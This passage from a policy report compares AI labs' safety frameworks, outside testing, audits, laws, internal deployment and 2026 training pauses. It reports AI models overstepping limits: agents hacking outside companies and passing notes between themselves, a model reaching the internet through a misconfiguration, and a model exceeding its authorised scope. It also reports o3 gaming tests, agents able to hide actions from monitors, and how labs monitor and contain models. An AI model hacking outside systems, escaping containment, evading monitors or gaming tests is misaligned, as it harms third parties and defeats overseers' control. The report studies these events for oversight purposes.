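Schuett and colleagues had too few respondents (51) to usefully split them between two wordings. With about 25 people per version, they could have reliably detected only a drop in support to around 70% or lower. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the approximation behind it works poorly when almost nobody disagrees. A careful team would recruit somewhat more people than the table suggests and use an exact test.

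Finding 268 specialists in AI safety and governance would be difficult, since the 2023 team invited only 92 people. Conference authors are much easier to reach. AI Impacts put each of its extinction questions to at least 655 of them, more than enough to detect a fall to 90% or even 95%, and it could easily add the two audit statements to its next round. But many of these authors know little about audits, so the experiment would measure how stating a cost affects the answers of a less informed group.

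A small survey of specialists could instead ask everyone both questions, the general one first. This needs fewer people because each person's two answers are compared with each other. If six of 51 people switched from agreeing to not agreeing, and nobody switched the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. But the second question reveals the purpose of the exercise. Some people would stick to their first answer to look principled, and others would change it because they assumed the researchers expected them to.

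If support did fall, the two-version design wouldn't show why. The longer statement adds both a delay and a competitor, and someone might accept the first but not the second. To separate their effects, researchers could use four versions that mention neither, only the delay, only the competitor, or both. They could also vary the delay from two weeks to a year to see where support starts to drop. They would also need to control for length, because extra words can affect answers even when they add no information. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which people reported more health problems when the interviewer asked a longer version of the same question.

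The longer statement describes the drawbacks of an audit but not what it might prevent, so it would also need a counterpart that was equally specific about the benefits. Another group could read that auditors had found a serious fault in the lab's previous model that its own staff had missed. Support might then hold up despite the three-month delay, which would suggest that experts were weighing the drawbacks against the benefits rather than rejecting any audit that had drawbacks.

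## Do companies assess, red-team and audit their models before release?

A company that adopts one of these practices has to settle details that the 2023 statements left open. By late 2026, the leading American labs were testing new models for dangerous capabilities and letting some outsiders test them. Other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China and Mistral in France, had published almost nothing about such tests. Audits whose terms the company doesn't control were still rare.

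A safety framework sets out what a company intends to do. When the company releases a new model, it publishes a system card reporting what it tested and found. Outsiders can confirm or contradict that report, but most work under an agreement with the company that limits what they can examine and publish.

### What companies promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. Its researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many of the criteria match practices that experts supported in the 2023 survey, so the study partly measures how much of that advice companies have put in writing.

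A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The four groups of criteria count equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average 34%, the highest overall score.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
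|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such systems. But a company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to unsolved scientific problems.

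On some criteria, a company could earn full marks by commissioning good evaluations from third parties instead of running them itself. Separate criteria covered external auditors and internal audit. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The promises on red teaming are narrow. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. Most frameworks name a few dangers in advance, typically biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a red team told to look for those could easily miss something else.

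These scores rate companies' documents, so a company can score well while breaking its commitments, and a careful company that writes little down will score badly. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, no longer contained them.

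The researchers also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well for promising an audit even if it then hired an incompetent auditor. SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

### Risk assessments and capability tests

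The Future of Life Institute compared what nine companies had each reported about a recent flagship model. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the comparison omits later releases such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Company and model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Below its threshold for novel weapons, unsure about known ones | Similar to the previous model | C+ |
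| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below its alert threshold | Reached its alert threshold, below its critical level | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test results, no risk level | Test results, no risk level | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One test score, not part of a risk assessment | F |
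| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | F |

The grades also reflect outside testing and rewards for people who find faults. The expert reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit.

A company that reported nothing may still have run tests. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and its questionnaire was meant to help with that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported, though xAI had answered for earlier editions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies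 also answered for the previous edition, so participation hasn't grown.

Mistral didn't explain why it ignored the questionnaire, but it told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, so its objection is fair for some indicators, such as those that assume a company can watch how customers use its model. But it is a poor objection to testing before release, which matters more for an open model because the company can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

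The four companies with the fullest reports all did something the 2023 respondents would recognise as a risk assessment. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get useful help with weapons from Claude Opus 4.7. They found it good at pulling together published work but weak on new approaches, and overconfident about whether particular steps would work. Anthropic couldn't be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for known weapons, and decided that the model needed its stronger safeguards.

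OpenAI relied more on comparisons with human scientists. One of its tests for GPT-5.5 had three questions about each of 52 failed laboratory procedures, with a threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Meta concluded that without safeguards, Muse Spark could substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or at least that it couldn't rule this out. Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

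Each company wrote its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had reached them, so OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "high risk" don't mean the same thing. SaferAI's researchers scored all 12 frameworks below 25% on how well they defined the amount of risk the company would accept.

Some of the tests have also become too easy to inform a decision. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a standard set of hacking challenges at the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on OpenAI's professional-level ones. To decide whether Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, Anthropic ran a set of tasks but relied instead on the trend in its models' overall capability and on the judgement of the official in charge of its framework, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

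A smaller problem is that the tested model and the released one may differ. Google DeepMind ticked a box on the questionnaire to say that it had changed its model after the final tests and described every change in the documentation. But in a comment below, it said that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the summary in the model card did not mention them. It had given details of this kind in a fuller report on the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro.

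Researchers also doubt how well test results predict a model's behaviour after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as companies move from chatbots to groups of AI agents that act with less supervision.

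Anthropic made a related criticism in a paper published on 13 November 2026, described by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Many tests send a model one harmful request and count how often it refuses. But a user could present a romance scam over several messages as an effort to find a partner for a widowed relative, and no single message would look alarming. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A high refusal rate isn't always good, since a model that refuses to talk about suicide at all would leave a person in distress without help.

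### Outside testers and red teams

Four of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire said they had commissioned outsiders to test their best public model before release.

| Company | Outside testers it named | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Biology, hacking, deception, ways around safeguards |
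| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Hacking |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control |
| Meta | Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Harmful requests, ways around safeguards, deception, hacking, biology |
| Z.ai | None | |

Anthropic's list may be incomplete, because the company referred readers to its system cards for more. Some of this work is red teaming in the ordinary sense. For instance, Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI also gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished information on how they worked, so that the institute's staff could attack them more effectively.

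OpenAI's practice seems to have changed little in a year. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that for its o3 model it had worked with the two government institutes, and with Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do). In its 2026 answer, OpenAI also named SecureBio, which specialises in biology, Gray Swan and FAR.AI. Apollo has continued to assess new models, and its *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, with comparisons to pre-release versions.

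The questionnaire asked only about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, and the answers show that this condition is hard to meet. OpenAI named METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. But METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer project. That left the government institutes as the only GPT-5.5 testers on OpenAI's list. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. Meta named Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025.

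A paid tester can still be honest, and companies would struggle to find enough qualified people to work for free. But a tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, and readers of a system card can't tell whether this affected the findings.

### When is a test an audit?

Publicly traded companies also pay their auditors, but accounting rules determine what the auditor checks, and the auditor signs an opinion that the company can't rewrite. Outside testers of AI models usually have neither protection, so the terms of each agreement matter a great deal.

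The company normally chooses what outside testers study. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing, in which outsiders use their own methods to assess a particular capability. A tester hired to study hacking can therefore choose how to study it, but isn't asked whether the company should have paid more attention to another risk.

Testers had moderate access to the models. OpenAI and Meta let at least one tester use a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. The questionnaire also listed higher levels of access, such as training the model further or examining its internal workings, but none of these three companies selected them. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues covered audits with this deeper access, so its favourable ratings may not apply to the audits companies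 now commission.

Testers also had little time. Two companies said the longest continuous access they gave any tester was "more than two weeks", and neither chose the option "more than three". A three-month audit, like the one in the hypothetical survey question described earlier, would take at least four times as long.

Companies also keep considerable control over the publication of test results. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release results, and it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, though it shows testers its summaries so they can correct errors. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its summaries. Anthropic lets testers publish after it reviews their findings, and it may remove some details. This control needn't distort the results. METR published its own account of one OpenAI model and said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.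 But readers have to rely on the tester's statement for that, and not every tester publishes.

METR has begun company-wide assessments that are closer to audits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one. It plans to repeat these assessments periodically instead of waiting for a release. But participation was voluntary, and each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

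### Late tests and earlier promises

Outsiders have sometimes had to assess models after release or in a hurry. OpenAI released a text-only version of GPT-4o in May 2024, and METR and Apollo Research assessed the model after that, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August. OpenAI later said that it had supported independent evaluations before deployment since GPT-4. That could still be true, because other outsiders may have tested GPT-4o earlier, but it doesn't mean that every outside assessment came before the public had the model.

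In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more work would have drawn better performance from the models, so its results may have understated their capabilities. It also found that o3 had manipulated tests to get a higher score. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR added that testing capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

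EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises a study of the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The study scored how far each company had kept its commitments, based on what the company had disclosed. The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

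| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Red-team models | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Mark AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Let outsiders find and report faults | 34.4% | 8 of 16 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | 11 of 16 |

OpenAI scored 100% on red teaming and on reporting by outsiders. The companies' low score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly reflects secrecy, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. Secrecy is a less convincing excuse for the score on outside reporting, because a company that wants strangers to report faults has to tell them how. This commitment was much less demanding than an audit, but half of the companies showed no sign of keeping it.

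### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on how well a company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators within the company, with the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from it, but its argument fits METR's remark about o3.

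In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise because it doesn't specify how much access the auditor or evaluator must have.

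OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms and welcomes the choice of partners. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success) and will set its own priorities within that run.

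Apollo's publication terms are better than those for ordinary pre-release tests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

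Mowshowitz argues that this still falls short of employee-level access, since OpenAI selects which models, data and records the evaluators see. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He seems right on both counts. The Goodfire agreement is the least like an audit, because Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want help finding and fixing faults. But the Apollo and METR agreements cover training and internal use, which most earlier testing of finished models didn't, and the evaluators could well find problems that they would miss in two weeks with a finished model.

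People who agree that evaluators should be independent still disagree about what would compromise that independence. NPR reports concerns about conflicts of interest and about how much more power companies have than their evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. A government requiring audits would have to decide which of these ties should disqualify an auditor.

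### What the law requires

Some of what the 2023 experts recommended is now compulsory in the EU. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing. Under the code, independent outsiders should also evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

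California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the day they release a new frontier model. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply without using any outside evaluators, but it has to disclose that. New York's RAISE Act has a matching rule and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists a matching rule in Illinois's SB 315, which it includes among state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

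California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small compared with what a delayed launch could cost a leading lab. It also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

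California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory but are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The table compares expert support in 2023 with what companies do and what the law requires in 2026. It leaves out promises to pause and checks before internal use, because both raise separate problems.

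| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | Conduct in 2026 | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish detailed assessments; most of the other five companies in the index publish little or nothing | EU since August 2025 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98% | The same four companies run broad tests; xAI reports narrower ones | EU since August 2025 |
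| Commission external red teams | 98% | The same four companies use outside testers, largely on the companies' terms | EU requires adversarial testing, not necessarily by outsiders |
| Commission outside audits of models | 98% | Mostly short commissioned tests; OpenAI signed longer embedded assessments in November | EU code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions; California requires companies to disclose how far outsiders were involved |
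| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 86% | Common among the leading American labs, in varying detail | Summaries required in California since January 2026 and in New York from January 2027; similar rule in Illinois's SB 315 |
| Commission outside audits of governance | 86% | Some companies took part in METR's voluntary review; six signed the White House accord on outside assessment of safety practices | Not required by California's SB 53 |

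## Do companies check models they use internally, and do they pause?

Most of the checks described so far concern models about to be released publicly, but labs could also act earlier. Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should treat internal deployment much like external deployment, and do a risk assessment first. They also asked whether labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". In 2026 the leading labs faced both situations.

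Of the 36 people who rated the statement on internal deployment, ten strongly agreed, 18 somewhat agreed and three disagreed. Its mean of 0.97 ranked 45th out of 50. Lab staff rated it slightly higher than everyone else did (1.10 against 0.83), so reluctance inside the labs doesn't explain the low score. The statement on pausing got much more support, with 38 of 51 people strongly agreeing and a mean of 1.61. Lab staff rated it lower than everyone else did (1.36 against 1.91). That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, but it didn't meet the survey's stricter threshold for significance.

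A third statement, which has become relevant since, was that labs should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by cutting their computers off from outside networks. Eighty percent agreed, compared with 98% who agreed that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities.

### Why a check at release comes too late

A new model can affect the outside world long before any customer uses it. During reinforcement learning, it attempts a huge number of tasks, many of which involve running code or using other software. Testers then give it harder tasks to find its limits, while staff may already be using it in their own work. If the company finishes its risk assessment a week before launch, all of this has already happened.

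Bodkin and colleagues make the same point about rules that apply only from public deployment. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If a model introduces a flaw into the software that trains its successor, the successor may inherit the problem. The lab may not be able to detect the problem, and would have to retrain the successor to remove it.

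Company policy can have a similar gap. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses large-scale risks from models it has deployed externally. It assesses internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The 2023 statement had neither limit.

Testing a model is itself risky. To find out the most a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, then ask it to do something like break into a computer. They therefore run the least restrained version of the model on the kind of task where a mistake could do the most harm. Nearly every expert supported dangerous capability evaluations, but the safety of these tests depends on how well the model is contained.

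OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A risk assessment based on the old evaluations might well have cleared the model for internal use. The episode supports closer checks on internal models, but it also suggests that assessing them beforehand would not be enough.

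### Models that broke out of tests

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also breached a second company, and that agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during its tests.

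How the companies ran their models probably mattered more in the recent high-profile incidents than whether customers had access to them, though Bodkin and colleagues say the incidents involved models that labs had not publicly deployed. Gioino reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the Hugging Face test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

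OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it had tested its public safeguards retrospectively and believed they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had an adequate defence but used it only for customers and not for the test involved, which is far from treating internal and external use alike.

OpenAI set out its first round of changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors watch the model as it works and refer anything suspicious to slower, more thorough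 detectors. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Companies rarely quantify the resources an internal safeguard requires. OpenAI's changes consist mainly of monitoring and containment, whereas the 2023 statement on internal deployment recommended a risk assessment before staff first use a model.

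Despite these changes, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training again, and blocked internet access from its research environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it then had teams of AI agents try to break out of these environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the problems and said it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that a capable agent could exploit with some effort.

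Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also uncovered several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The problem therefore went well beyond one badly designed test, though the number of organisations doesn't show how serious the cases were.

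### What researchers and staff said in the autumn

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the 2023 survey, criticised the labs' internal practices at a briefing on 29 September. One of them, Alan Chan, said models inside labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards had not been deployed. He said this might have contributed to recent incidents but didn't name a specific case, according to Gioino, who reported his remarks on 2 October. Chan also suspected that the evaluations labs publish before a release don't represent how they have actually used the model.

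Chan and his colleague Sam Manning had just published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so they are not hostile outsiders. But because Chan relied partly on incidents the companies had disclosed, his remarks are more an expert interpretation of those incidents than independent evidence of what happens inside labs.

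More direct evidence came in November from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought that companies should stop training new models entirely.

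The sources were anonymous, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. The article is good evidence that this debate is happening but weak evidence of how many employees are on each side.

By late 2026, people were discussing whether to reserve the most capable models for internal use as a safety measure. Field and colleagues' interviewees had mostly expected this for commercial reasons. Keeping a model internal would make it harder for criminals to misuse, but would do little about a model that acts against its instructions, since OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models when the break-ins happened. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

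### From promises to pauses

Companies wrote conditions for pausing before they had occasion to use them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies, which provided for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient.

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026 when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could still choose to pause during a close race, when a company would be most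 tempted to keep going, but it no longer promised to. Participants in the 2023 workshop had listed this kind of competitive pressure as an obstacle.

Despite this, several pauses followed within months. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which types of work could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August.

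On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused Astra and cyber-related work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and much of this was still on hold on 18 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said its safeguards were now good enough for release.

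Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a lab can stop using some training environments without pausing all work on a model. Still, the two companies' conduct differed less than Anthropic's first statement suggested.

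OpenAI's second pause in training followed the September incident and lasted 11 days. That month it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Good results for one version evidently don't guarantee good behaviour in the next. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra had never tried to reach forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56% of the time.

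| Began in 2026 | Company | What came before | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI | New kinds of failure during internal use | Access to a model for long-running tasks | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| July | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Varied by type of work |
| July or August | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
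| July or August | OpenAI | The same | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Astra and cyber-related work below the new security standard | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| By August | Anthropic | Break-ins during tests, disclosed in July | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
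| September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Release planned for October | Shelved |
| By November | Anthropic | Need for more security | Early training of a recent model | Not stated |

The last row is based on what an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who reported that the company had delayed the first stage of a model's training to allow for more security.

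As far as the public record shows, the companies made these decisions themselves. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plan to delay Astra. It is less clear who decided within each company. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Under Anthropic's plan, high-risk cases go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But OpenAI doesn't name the body that made the decision in either of its posts about the August pauses. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but that statement doesn't identify them. Outsiders can't tell whether the formal process worked or a few executives stepped in.

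### Did a rule or an incident trigger the pauses?

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a company following a rule it had written in advance. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at its Critical level, during development as well as before release. When it found signs that Astra might be at that level, it held back work that lacked those safeguards. This is also the closest match to the scenario in the 2023 statement, where a lab detects a dangerous capability and pauses.

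The two-week pause is harder to classify. Altman suggested that OpenAI was keeping its word, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. The company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in its own post, OpenAI attributed its work on safeguards to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra, and said it needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. This suggests that the framework alone would not have led to everything OpenAI did.

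The 11-day pause followed an incident. OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable at hacking since February, so it learned more from the incident about what they would do when a barrier failed than about what they could do. A rule based only on capability might not have stopped training at that point.

Pausing after an incident is much better than carrying on, and OpenAI used its second pause to find and fix weaknesses. But this approach works only if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from and someone notices it. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents' activity in July.

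If a lab had to produce a safety case before a large training run, it would have to show in advance that its barriers and monitoring were adequate, rather than stop after they had failed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. As with a pre-training risk assessment, there would be no new model to test, but a lab can test its barriers with an existing model, as OpenAI did after the September incident.

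Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger, which is that staff don't understand what their AI systems have produced. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. If they didn't understand it well enough, work on that piece would stop until they did. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has taken over their research, but that neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

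In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November he proposed common limits on models, which developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman supported the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

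Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at step *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is:

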